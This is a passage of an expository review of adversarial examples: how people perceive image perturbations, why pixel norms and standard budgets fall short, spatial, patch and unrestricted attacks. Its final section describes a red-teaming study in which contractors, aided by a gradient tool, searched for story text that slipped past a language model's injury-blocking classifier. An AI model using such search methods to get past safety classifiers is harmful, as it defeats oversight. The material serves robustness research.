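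The size of the smallest perturbation that would have worked remains uncertain. A fixed-budget attack may use the full 8/255 on an image when 1/255 would have been enough. Minimum-norm attacks give a better estimate, but it is still an upper limit. In Salman and colleagues' comparison, which included ordinarily trained networks, PGD's distances were up to five times the certified ones. With a fivefold gap, if an attack finds an error at a distance of 0.010, there could be another as close as 0.002. The exact results on small networks suggest that the nearest error is usually much closer to 0.010 than to 0.002.

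## Why people do not notice the changes

People usually see the same thing in an adversarial image as in the original. They may be unable to see the perturbation, or they may see it and still name the same object. In some experiments, the perturbation also made people more likely to give the wrong answer that the attacker chose for the network.

### How small the changes are

The usual L∞ budget for ImageNet is 4/255, so each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour picture can change by at most 1.6% of its range. If every value changes by that much, the perturbation's L2 length is 0.0157 × √150,528, or about 6.1. If the picture's values have a root mean square of 0.5, the picture's L2 length is 194, so the perturbation's length is about 3% of the picture's.

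In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) tested whether people can see changes of this size. They showed 330 people examples of heavily and lightly perturbed pictures, then asked them to judge 50 images of birds, made up of ten photographs, each in its original form and with four sizes of perturbation.

| L∞ budget | Share of the brightness range | L2 length if every value moves fully | Did people notice? |
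|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.4% | 1.5 | Mostly not |
| 2/255 | 0.8% | 3.0 | Mostly not |
| 4/255 | 1.6% | 6.1 | More often than not |
| 8/255 | 3.1% | 12.2 | Over 80% of the time |

Redgrave and Czajka suggest that perturbations of 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as truly successful attacks. But their participants were looking for alterations, and four images in five had one. Someone glancing at one photograph for another reason would probably notice less.

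### What the eye can pick up

The contrast of a pattern is how far its light and dark parts differ from its average brightness, as a share of that average. On a mid-grey background, moving pixel values up and down by 4/255 gives a contrast of about 3% in those values. The contrast in the light leaving the screen is about 7%, because a typical screen's light output is roughly proportional to the pixel value raised to the power 2.2. In good conditions, people can see broad stripes with a contrast below 1%, so the small size of the change does not fully explain why people miss it.

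Fine detail is harder to see. Human vision is most sensitive to patterns with a few pairs of light and dark stripes per degree of visual angle. One degree is about the width of a finger at arm's length. Sensitivity falls steeply for finer stripes, and at 50 or 60 pairs per degree they blur into an even grey. If a picture 224 pixels wide fills 6 degrees, stripes one pixel wide have about 19 pairs per degree, which makes them much finer than the stripes people see best.

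People also see less detail away from the centre of their gaze. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that human vision has high resolution only in about the central 5 degrees of the visual field, while a network receives the whole picture at the same resolution. A perturbation that depends on fine detail near the edge of a picture may therefore affect the network but not the viewer.

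Texture also hides faint patterns. A pattern is harder to see on top of another with similar spacing and direction, an effect vision scientists call masking. Noise that would stand out against a clear sky can disappear in grass or fur, so an attacker can gain a lot by choosing where to put it. *IAP* (2025) presents an attack that changes only one patch of the image and takes visibility into account when placing and optimising that patch. In a test, 28 people with a background in machine learning picked out the attacked image in 4.2% of pairs, compared with 94.5% for an ordinary patch attack.

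A network can add up tiny changes that the eye averages away. Suppose the eye averages each block of 4 by 4 values, while a linear model gives each value a weight of m or −m in no regular pattern. Raising each value by ε where the weight is positive and lowering it by ε where the weight is negative changes the model's score by 16εm per block. The block's average brightness typically changes by only ε/4, because the rises and falls mostly cancel. Raising all 16 values by ε would change the average by the full ε, but the effects on the score would mostly cancel.

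### Why norms measure visibility poorly

When a picture of black and white vertical stripes, each eight pixels wide, shifts sideways by one pixel, one column in eight changes from black to white or from white to black. The L∞ size of the change is therefore 1, the largest possible. At 224 by 224 pixels, its L2 size is 137. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, put the typical distance between two different ImageNet photographs at about 130. Yet someone who saw the two striped pictures one after the other, in slightly different places, would have trouble telling them apart.

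Two images a small distance apart can also differ greatly in meaning. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, looked for the closest pairs of MNIST digits from different classes. One pair, a 7 and a 9, had an L2 distance of only 3.21. Changing every pixel of a digit by 0.3 gives an L2 distance of 8.4, yet people can usually still read the digit. Goodfellow preferred L∞ for most work on adversarial examples because it allows perturbations that are large under the other norms without changing the class.

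*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) measured how strong a perturbation must be before people notice it. The researchers applied ten kinds of perturbation, including ones from the fast gradient sign method and PGD, to each of the photographs, which showed a panda, a macaw and a cat. Participants pressed a key to strengthen the perturbation step by step and stopped when the picture looked just noticeably different from the original. The researchers excluded inattentive participants, which left 42 people.

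If a norm measured visibility, people would stop at about the same size for every kind of perturbation. For the macaw, they stopped at a median L2 length of 4.1 for the PGD perturbation but 17.3 when every value moved towards the middle of the brightness range. These lengths correspond to typical changes of 2 and 8.5 brightness levels out of 255. At the same length, the PGD noise was therefore easier to see than a gradual fading of the whole picture, so adversarial perturbations must escape notice for some reason other than being harder to see than any other change of the same length. Pressing the key back and forth makes the noise flicker, which may have helped people to see it.

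L∞ was no better a measure of what people notice. In the cat image, people noticed a change to a small central rectangle when it reached 35 brightness levels, but a change to a much larger square at 12. Another comparison ruled out every Lp norm. Two perturbations each changed 288 red values by equal amounts, one at random places and the other around the cat's eyes. When the amounts are the same, the two perturbations have the same size under every such norm, but the median person noticed the scattered changes at 62 levels and those around the eyes at 37.

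In an earlier study, Sharif and colleagues (2018) asked people to name the object in small images rather than look for changes. According to Sen and colleagues' description of the study, people might put two altered copies of the same image in different categories even if both were equally far from the original under L0 (the number of changed values), L2 or L∞. Norms therefore do not reliably predict whether people will see a change or whether it will alter what they recognise.

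Whether people notice a perturbation depends on the attack as well as the budget. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compares four attacks on models that process both images and text, all with a budget of 16/255. Ten people each saw 40 attacked images, were told that half were perturbed, and were asked to select the 20 that looked most perturbed. They selected 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another, and about 30% from each of the other two. In a separate test of the paper's own attack, people who were looking for perturbations identified 42% of the altered images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka's participants noticed over 80% at 8/255, but that study used different pictures and a different attack.

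Other measures are designed to follow human vision more closely. The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. LPIPS runs both images through a neural network and compares the activity in its layers, with weights chosen to match people's judgments of which of two distorted copies is closer to an original. Sen and colleagues found that SSIM and a distance based on a neural network did not fit their data either. Among the measures they tried, the L3 norm fit best, but only approximately. It sums the cubes of the changes and takes the cube root.

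An attack can also distort the network-based measure used to judge it. appliedAI, a German AI institute, created PGD examples for an image classifier and compared them with controls made by adding perturbations from other images. The two sets looked similar, but the classifier misclassified 99% of the attacked images and 7% of the controls. LPIPS distances were generally larger for the attacked images when LPIPS used the same type of network as the classifier. With other networks, the difference nearly vanished for PGD, but a different type of attack still distorted the distances. appliedAI concluded that comparisons between attacks still need surveys of people.

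### Patterns that predict labels

A perturbation that looks like noise may still carry information about the classes. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are not Bugs, they are Features*, argue that training makes a classifier use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that mean nothing to people. They define a feature as a function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

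average of y·f(x) > 0.

A feature is robustly useful if its average correlation with the label stays above zero when an adversary chooses the most damaging permitted perturbation for every image. A non-robust feature is useful, but the adversary can remove or reverse its correlation with the label.

Suppose each of 10,000 pixels averages 0.01 brighter than a neutral value in pictures of cats and 0.01 darker in pictures of dogs. Random variation with a standard deviation of 0.1 hides this difference in any one pixel. But the sum of all the pixels' differences from neutral averages 100 for cats and −100 for dogs, with a standard deviation of only 10, so it separates the classes almost perfectly. An adversary with an L∞ budget of 0.02 can reverse the pattern, and a person would still see the same animal.

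To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled:

1. Take a photograph, for instance of a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network answer "cat".
3. Label the altered photograph "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Do the same for the rest of the training set, and train a new network on the result.

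The new network then classified unaltered test photographs with good accuracy. None of its training pictures had a correct label, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the chosen classes.

In one version of the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose the new class at random. In another, the original class determined the new one, so all dogs might be labelled "cat". A network that learned the visible shapes from this second version would call a normal dog a cat, but the trained network still did well on normal photographs. They also built a training set that kept mainly the features used by a PGD-trained network. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with good robust accuracy, so the vulnerability depends partly on the training data.

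The main criticism is that adversarial examples may also have other causes. Ilyas and colleagues credit this point to Nakkiran and accept it, claiming only that non-robust features are enough to keep ordinary networks vulnerable. Adversarial examples for the networks with random weights discussed earlier clearly have another cause, because those networks have learned nothing from data. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary is another clear case, because an attacker can cross it by changing a value that is the same in every real image and so predicts nothing.

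Ilyas and colleagues also mention a second criticism, by Goh, that a perturbation may slightly change robust features as well. Goh found that these changes alone could give a small amount of accuracy when the new class was random. The changes can't easily explain the version in which all dogs are relabeled as cats, because there the visible features point to the wrong answer. The experiment is good evidence that some perturbations contain predictive patterns, but it doesn't measure what share of adversarial examples depend on them.

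The theory also explains why the same perturbation often fools separately trained networks, since they learned similar non-robust features from similar data. If people were sensitive to some of those features, adversarial examples made for networks would affect people too.

### Seeing the change but keeping the answer

People often see a perturbation without changing their answer about what the image shows. Elsayed and colleagues used an L∞ budget of 32/255, large enough to notice on a screen, and reported that viewers with unlimited time generally still recognised the original object. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found that people made relatively few mistakes when naming single images with perturbations of up to 16/255.

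Large perturbations do cause some mistakes even without a time limit. Veerabadran and colleagues asked 50 people to tell cats from dogs at 32/255. The error rate was 13.5% with adversarial perturbations and 8.9% with the same perturbations turned upside down. This difference may arise partly because the adversarial perturbations happen to cover details that distinguish the two animals.

People who are not fooled by an adversarial image may still be able to guess the network's answer. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested this in eight experiments, most with about 200 people each. One used 100 handwritten digits that an attack had altered, in some cases by changing up to 14% of the pixels. Participants had to guess which digit, other than the original, the network had classified each image as. Zhou and Firestone reported that 89% of participants agreed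 with the network more often than chance.

That figure shows how many people did better than chance, but not how much better they did. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalysed the data and found that the average participant chose the network's digit 16% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. In two other experiments, people chose among 48 labels for abstract patterns that a network had confidently identified as objects. About 90% of participants did better than chance, but average agreement with the network was only 10%, compared with 2% expected from guessing. None of the 335 participants agreed with the network on even half of the images.

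Dujmović and colleagues then ran an experiment with ten of the abstract patterns and four labels for each, one of which was the network's. When the other three were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the other three fitted the pattern's colours and shapes about as well as the network's did, agreement fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. For example, the alternatives for an orange curve that the network labelled a volcano were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People can recognise some of what the network responds to, but usually not enough to identify its label.

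### Being swayed by the perturbation

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations change people's answers when they have very little time. They added a layer to each of ten networks that blurred the image away from the centre, as the eye does, and then built perturbations to fool all ten at once. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

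As a control, the experimenters also turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. This kept its size and texture but removed almost all of its effect on networks. Each participant did up to three sets of trials: pets, vegetables, and spiders and snakes. In 61 of the 91 combinations of a person and a set, accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation than with the upside-down one. When the picture showed something else, such as an aeroplane, people chose the class favoured by the perturbation in more than half of the trials. Noise that only made pictures harder to see would not produce this bias.

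Veerabadran and colleagues also report a brief-viewing experiment in which error rates were 4 to 9 percentage points higher than in the control. The total number of participants and the number in each set exactly match those in the 2018 study, so this is probably the same data and not an independent replication.

Their other experiments used smaller perturbations and no time limit. In one, 389 people saw two copies of the same picture, such as an omelette. One copy was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and participants had to say which looked more like a cat. They had to choose even when both copies clearly showed an omelette, so the experiment can reveal an influence too weak to change what anyone would normally say the picture shows. In other trials, participants had to say which copy looked more like a truck, which rules out a preference for the less distorted picture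 as the explanation.

With a budget of 2/255, people chose the copy favoured by the perturbation 52% of the time, as they would if the perturbation determined 4% of their choices and they guessed the rest. A network not used to create the perturbations chose the favoured copy 85.3% of the time, which corresponds to the perturbation determining about 71% of choices. The effect on people grew with the budget and averaged between 5 and 7 percentage points above chance across budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. Perturbations from networks with self-attention, which can compare distant parts of an image directly, looked more like the intended class to people than those from convolutional networks.

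Gaziv and colleagues found a much larger effect by using networks trained on PGD examples. They showed 119 people each picture for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. They concentrated on L2 budgets of up to 30, equivalent to changing every value by about 20 brightness levels. They had estimated that random noise of this size does not stop people from recognising objects.

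Perturbations from an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers at any budget up to 30. With perturbations from a PGD-trained network, about 90% of answers at a budget of 30 no longer named the original animal. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, while guessing would give 11%. Results were similar for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as they changed those of a separately trained network of the same robust type.

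The effect begins at sizes common in the literature. People chose the targeted animal more than 10% of the time once the L2 budget reached about 9, which is less than the 12.2 that an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows on the same images. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) makes a similar but informal observation that when changes of up to 8/255 fooled its model on small CIFAR-100 images, they quite often changed what people saw in the same way.

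These results weaken the assumption that a change within the budget never alters what a picture shows. They also make it harder to say what counts as a mistake. If 90% of viewers no longer see a dog in an altered photograph of a dog, the attack may have fooled them, or it may have turned the photograph into a picture of a different animal. Elsayed and colleagues recognised this problem but could still say they had fooled people, since viewers with more time gave the original answer. An attack that works without a time limit would need another standard of correctness.

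### A worst case for people

Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answers with respect to an image, so the experiments used perturbations made for networks and tested whether they also worked on people. Gaziv and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds for this reason. Elsayed and colleagues give two possible explanations for the difference between hurried and unhurried viewers. Feedback connections in the brain may make unhurried viewers more robust, or these viewers may have weaknesses of their own that attacks designed for networks do not exploit.

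Estimating the gradient from people's answers would take an impractical number of trials. Suppose the best perturbation of some length raises the rate of a particular answer by 40 percentage points, and smaller effects add up linearly. A random perturbation of the same length on a 224-by-224 colour picture would typically change the rate by 40/388, or about 0.1 points. Measuring a rate near 50% with a standard error of 0.1 points takes 250,000 answers, and a search would need to test many directions.

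Using a network as a stand-in for people is practical, but robust networks still match human judgment poorly. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two PGD-trained networks confidently disagreed. The pictures could differ from real photographs by any amount. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' answers, with ten judging each picture.

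Each of the four networks agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures aimed at it, no better than a coin toss. The majority answer of the other participants predicted each person's answer at least 85% of the time, so the pictures were not simply ambiguous. On pictures aimed at other networks, the four agreed with people 65% to 72% of the time. Another 17 robust networks averaged 67%, while pairs of people agreed 81% of the time. Among these 17, networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often.

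A network's weaknesses were thus much clearer when the search targeted that network. Nobody has been able to run a comparable search on one person. Reznik and colleagues cite Kriegeskorte's suggestion that individual people may have hidden vulnerabilities of their own, but their experiment could not test this. Models of individual viewers might eventually help find such vulnerabilities. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes a dataset that could be used to build these models. It contains 116,715 answers from 246 people about digits generated either to be ambiguous to networks or to make networks disagree.

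Veerabadran and colleagues point out that Ford and colleagues' reasoning about errors under noise applies to any classifier, including a person. This gives an argument for human adversarial examples that does not require a gradient. Suppose a person misclassifies 1% of the copies of a picture when each copy has random noise of L2 length 30 added to it. By the inequality that Ford and colleagues used, at least half of the noisy copies would then lie within an L2 distance of about 0.18 of a copy that the person misclassifies. That distance is equivalent to changing about 2,100 of the picture's 150,528 values by one brightness level.

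But the inequality assumes that the same image always gets the same answer. People sometimes press the wrong key or look away, so they may answer differently when shown the same image again. If such lapses caused all of the 1% of errors, every copy would have the same small chance of a wrong answer, and there might be no nearby image that reliably fools the person.

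## What the limit to small perturbations leaves out

The standard L∞ budgets, which most papers take from earlier papers, are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. An attack searches for the worst case only within that distance of a test image, so the choice of budget affects the result as much as the strength of the attack does.

### Where the usual budgets come from

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that a classifier should ignore changes too fine for a camera to record, but that only justifies budgets below 1/255. They defended their budget of 0.25 for MNIST differently, arguing that each pixel records little more than ink or no ink, so a classifier should cope with values that are off by a quarter of the range in either direction, and that people can read such digits easily. Neither argument justifies a budget of 8/255 for colour photographs.

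Mądry and colleagues used a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 in 2017. They wanted the permitted perturbations to capture which images look alike to people, but they don't explain in the main text of their paper why they chose this number. Other limits were still common a year later. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) used 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.005, just over 1/255, on a reduced version of ImageNet.

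*RobustBench* set the perturbation limits for its leaderboard at 8/255 and 4/255, using thresholds from the literature. Researchers had chosen those thresholds so that the true label should stay the same for every ordinary image. *SORA* (2026) still uses 8/255 for most datasets because earlier work did, but lowers the limit to 3/255 for a set of greyscale tissue images to avoid accidentally changing the true label.

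The L2 budgets are just as conventional. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) takes 0.5 as the standard value for CIFAR-10 and scales it roughly with √d, where d is the number of values in the image. This rule gives 3.5 for a 224-by-224 colour photograph, which has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, and the paper uses 3 for ImageNet.

A fixed budget makes the problem precise, so different teams can compare results. It also saves labelling, because an altered photograph of a dog keeps the label "dog" without anyone looking at it, so a computer can score millions of attacks. According to Gilmer and colleagues, who include Goodfellow, the norm limit in the 2014 paper was meant as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, in the hope that solutions would carry over to other problems. By 2018, the best solutions mostly involved training directly on the norm-limited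 attack, and they did not seem to carry over.

### Few attackers need to be invisible

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling case. Many attackers would benefit from subtlety, but an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one or start from a different input.

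"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" describes a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past a program that recognises copyrighted video. The viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they will put up with cropping, a wide border or a recording filmed from a television screen, as long as they can follow the fight. Within that limit, the pirate can make changes as large and obvious as he likes.

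In another scenario, a face-recognition system is used to detect a group of people who are banned from an area, and guards look out for suspicious behaviour. The group needs to get only one member inside. It can send any member in any disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. The guards don't know what the banned people look like, so the disguise does not have to resemble anyone's usual appearance, and there is no original image from which to measure a perturbation.

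An attacker may not need to alter anything at all. Any model with errors on its test set is open to someone who simply tries ordinary inputs until one fails, and many defences against small perturbations increase those errors. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks show the trade-off. PGD training reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%, but raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 3.5% to 45.8%. If a share p of all inputs comes from a PGD attacker, the PGD-trained network makes fewer errors overall only when

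42.3p > 7.9(1 − p),

that is, when p is above about 16%.

The paper includes a disagreement about how to weigh such errors. The main text argues that, if nothing is known about the attacker, a model that is wrong on a larger volume of inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow, a coauthor, replies in a separate subsection that volume is usually irrelevant because security depends on whether errors are easy to find and repeat. For example, the perturbations from the fast gradient sign method fill no volume, but an attacker can find them reliably.

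The usual argument for small perturbation budgets is that a reliable model should give the same answer if nothing that matters in a picture has changed, whether or not an attacker caused the change. *RobustBench* calls robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient. This is a good reason to count a failure against a model, but a weaker reason to prefer the model with the higher score, because that model may have gained its robustness by becoming worse at something else.

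### Rotations and shifts

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) lets the attacker rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about a tenth of its width in each direction. People usually recognise the result at once, but such changes are very large in any pixel norm. The attacker chooses only three numbers, so it is practical to try all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. A grid with five settings for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would have about 10²¹⁴⁷ points.

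The team compared this grid search with 200 steps of gradient search on the same three numbers. The table shows the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks.

| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random rotation and shift | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random choices | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
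| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, choosing the angle and shift by following the gradient lowered accuracy about as much as choosing them once at random. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and shift, they found many low peaks where a gradient search would stop, and on MNIST they also found large flat regions. They suggest that these peaks are a serious obstacle because there are so few dimensions. A search in pixel space has thousands of other directions to try.

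Grid search probably comes close to the true worst case here. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) also found that it was a stronger attack than gradient search and that a finer grid of 7,500 combinations lowered accuracy only slightly more.

These failures are also far more common than failures under small random noise. For a significant share of images, at least a fifth of the grid caused an error, so ten random choices from the grid would have at least an 89% chance of including a failure. Cutting off the edges of the picture does not explain the errors. The team retrained the networks with a black border around each image so that nothing was cut off, and grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

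PGD training against small perturbations gave little protection against rotations and shifts. Under grid search, accuracy was 6.0% for a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network and 1.2% for a PGD-trained MNIST network, compared with 26.0% for the ordinary MNIST network. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 69%, and taking a vote over the network's predictions on several random transformations of each input raised it to 82%. These classifiers all date from the 2010s, so the percentages are not estimates for current models. The failure of gradient search still shows that a strong attack for one kind of change can be weak for another.

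### Visible changes

A patch attack can change one region of a picture by any amount. Suppose a patch covers 5% of a 224-by-224 colour photograph and changes each value there by half the brightness range. The change then has an L2 size of about 43, about seven times the maximum under an L∞ budget of 4/255. People can see the patch and still tell what the rest of the picture shows.

The best-known physical examples are stop signs with stickers that make a classifier misread them. Gilmer and colleagues question whether this attack is realistic, since a vandal could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over. Either method works in any light and requires no knowledge of machine learning. A self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

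They also tested visible changes on Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained MNIST network, which had withstood PGD on most digits at an L∞ budget of 0.3. One attack changed the background freely but left the digit and the pixels around it untouched, and it reduced accuracy to zero. A cruder attack, which used only the network's predictions, drew a single line across the image at a random angle and took a median of six attempts to cause an error.

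### Adversarial examples without an original

An attacker can also create an image from scratch. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) does this with a generator network trained to produce pictures of a chosen class. The attack searches the generator's possible outputs for one that the target classifier gets wrong, and people then check that the picture belongs to the intended class. A limit on perturbation size doesn't apply to this attack, because it doesn't perturb an existing image.

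*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with almost no limits on the input. Models would have to distinguish birds from bicycles, and attackers, who could see the whole model, could submit any picture. Because a submission might not be an altered copy of a labeled picture, human judges would have to label it. An attack would succeed only if all the judges agreed that the picture clearly showed one of the two, and the model confidently chose the other.

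A model may decline to answer, but it has to answer for at least 80% of ordinary pictures. A single confident mistake defeats it, and the first model to go undefeated for 90 days would win the main prize. The contest therefore measures the worst case over all unambiguous pictures of birds and bicycles, whereas robust accuracy is an average over test images.

The organisers began with a warm-up that used fixed attacks. The scoreboard in the contest's online repository, also called *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, lists an undefended network trained on ImageNet. When it left a fifth of the pictures unanswered, the network scored 100% on ordinary pictures and 92.2% on rotated and shifted ones, but only 1.6% under the gradient-free attack SPSA. In December 2019, a defended network scored 100% on every attack in the warm-up.

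Brown and colleagues wanted an open contest because they expected some defences to do well on the fixed attacks without being robust to new ones. In April 2020 the organisers were still preparing to launch it. Ecosyste.ms' *Awesome*, an index of open-source projects, shows no change to the repository between September 2020 and October 2024. The perfect warm-up score is therefore weak evidence of how the network would do against people free to invent new attacks.

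### When the true label changes inside the budget

A researcher can't always cover more of these cases by raising the budget, because a large enough perturbation can turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another, and then a model that keeps its answer is wrong. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example. A digit classifier that first turns every pixel fully black or white, depending on whether it is above 0.5, ignores most small changes. But grey strokes that stay just below that threshold can turn a 1 into a 4 for a human reader without changing the black-and-white version that the classifier uses.

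Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define the smallest perturbation that changes the true label as

ε*(x) = min ‖δ‖, over all δ for which people would give x + δ a different label.

ε*(x) is the human counterpart of the minimum distortion r(x), which is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's output from the original label. If r(x) is larger than ε*(x), some perturbation changes the label people give without changing the model's. Increasing r(x) is therefore an improvement only up to ε*(x).

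No single limit on perturbation size can match people's judgment for every kind of change. In one ImageNet photograph, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple takes an L2 change of 19, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A model that gives the same answer for every change of that size fails to recognize the pineapple, but a model that is robust only to smaller changes may still misclassify the noisy image.

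No simple choice of norm solves this. Suppose a distance measure placed every picture closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. Giving each picture the label of its nearest labelled example would then classify every picture correctly, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task.

Researchers tested how often perturbations within the size limits used for MNIST change a digit's true label. For each digit, their program searched for a similar-looking digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and then moved the original as far towards it as the limit permitted. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the labels gave the same new digit.

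| L∞ budget | Label changed by the program | Label changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They then tested a certified network, whose developers had proved that it gives the correct original answer for 87% of test digits under every perturbation of up to 0.4, on the 0.4 images. On the program's 100 images, the network's answer matched the original label 96% of the time but people's new labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but the original answer it guaranteed was often wrong for the changed image.

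PGD training at 0.3 also made this kind of error more likely. Among the images the program made at 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people on 33% of those that had changed label, and the PGD-trained network agreed on none. These percentages are rough because only about a fifth of the 100 images had changed label. But in a wider comparison, networks trained with larger budgets did steadily worse on such images.

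These results also affect how to interpret exact verification at large budgets. Tjeng and colleagues' verifier counted every change of answer within a budget of 0.4 as an error, but some of those changes may have been correct. The solver found the exact worst case for a problem that assumes the original label still applies.

For colour photographs, the usual budgets are smaller relative to the changes that alter a label. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes CIFAR-10 perturbations as barely detectable at 16/255 but as severely altering the class at 30/255. This judgment was based on looking at examples, not on a test with participants. Tramèr and colleagues point out that some defences are nevertheless designed to be robust at 32/255.

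Standard attacks can also produce images whose correct label is unclear. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examines the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that its best network got wrong under AutoAttack. The researchers judged 727 of the altered images invalid, based on answers from people and GPT-4. Excluding them would raise the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. Some of a model's apparent remaining vulnerability may therefore come from invalid images in the test.

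### Catastrophic inputs

In AI safety research, the worst case often means any input that makes a system fail catastrophically, no matter how much it differs from the test data. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who co-wrote the bird-or-bicycle proposal, worries about such inputs because a powerful system might do irreversible damage the first time it fails. In that case, even a very low failure rate would not be enough.

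A system given a strange input may handle it badly, as an image classifier does when it labels a panda a gibbon, or it may continue to act competently but towards a goal that nobody intended. Christiano is mainly worried about the second kind of failure, and hopes that it is rarer and easier to rule out than the first.

Even after long testing, a system in wide use could still fail in a way that no tester had found. Suppose it takes 2ᴺ seconds of testing to find the Nth failure. A year of testing then finds 24 failures, and a thousand years finds only ten more.

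Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tried such a search on text in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), a project that Christiano had proposed. A language model wrote the next sentence of a story, and a classifier had to block any sentence in which a character was injured. The fictional injuries stood in for a catastrophe that must never happen. Contractors could write any story and continuation they liked, and succeeded if the classifier let through a description of an injury.

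The team trained the classifier on the failures that contractors found and on automatic paraphrases of them. They also built a tool that used the gradient to highlight the most influential words and that suggested replacements to lower the classifier's injury score. People still had to judge whether the new text contained an injury, because no formula could do so.

| Average time to find a failure | Before this training | After it |
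|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Ordinary testing did not reveal this improvement. Among about 100,000 newly sampled story passages, 2,447 contained an injury, and the classifier missed two of them both before and after the full training. Two misses in 2,447 are consistent with a true miss rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so a test of this size could not have detected a large change. To keep the miss rate this low, the classifier also blocked about a quarter of the harmless passages.

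The failures contractors found after training tended to be milder. In a small sample, the worst failure of the original classifier described the loss of a hand, while the worst failure of the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died. But the researchers found failures with direct injuries when they used the tool themselves with different strategies. The contractors' results therefore depended on how they searched, just as the measured robustness of an image classifier depends on the attack.

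A small-perturbation attack can prove that a system fails on some input, which refutes any claim that it never fails. It also shows that a system with good average performance can still fail on inputs close to ordinary ones. But even when no error exists within the perturbation budget, the system may still fail on a rotated picture, an unusual story or any other input outside it. The 10,000 L∞ regions of radius 8/255 around the CIFAR-10 test images together contain at most about one in 10³⁶⁹⁰ of all possible images. Most of the rest are meaningless noise, but they also include every other photograph that someone might show the model.

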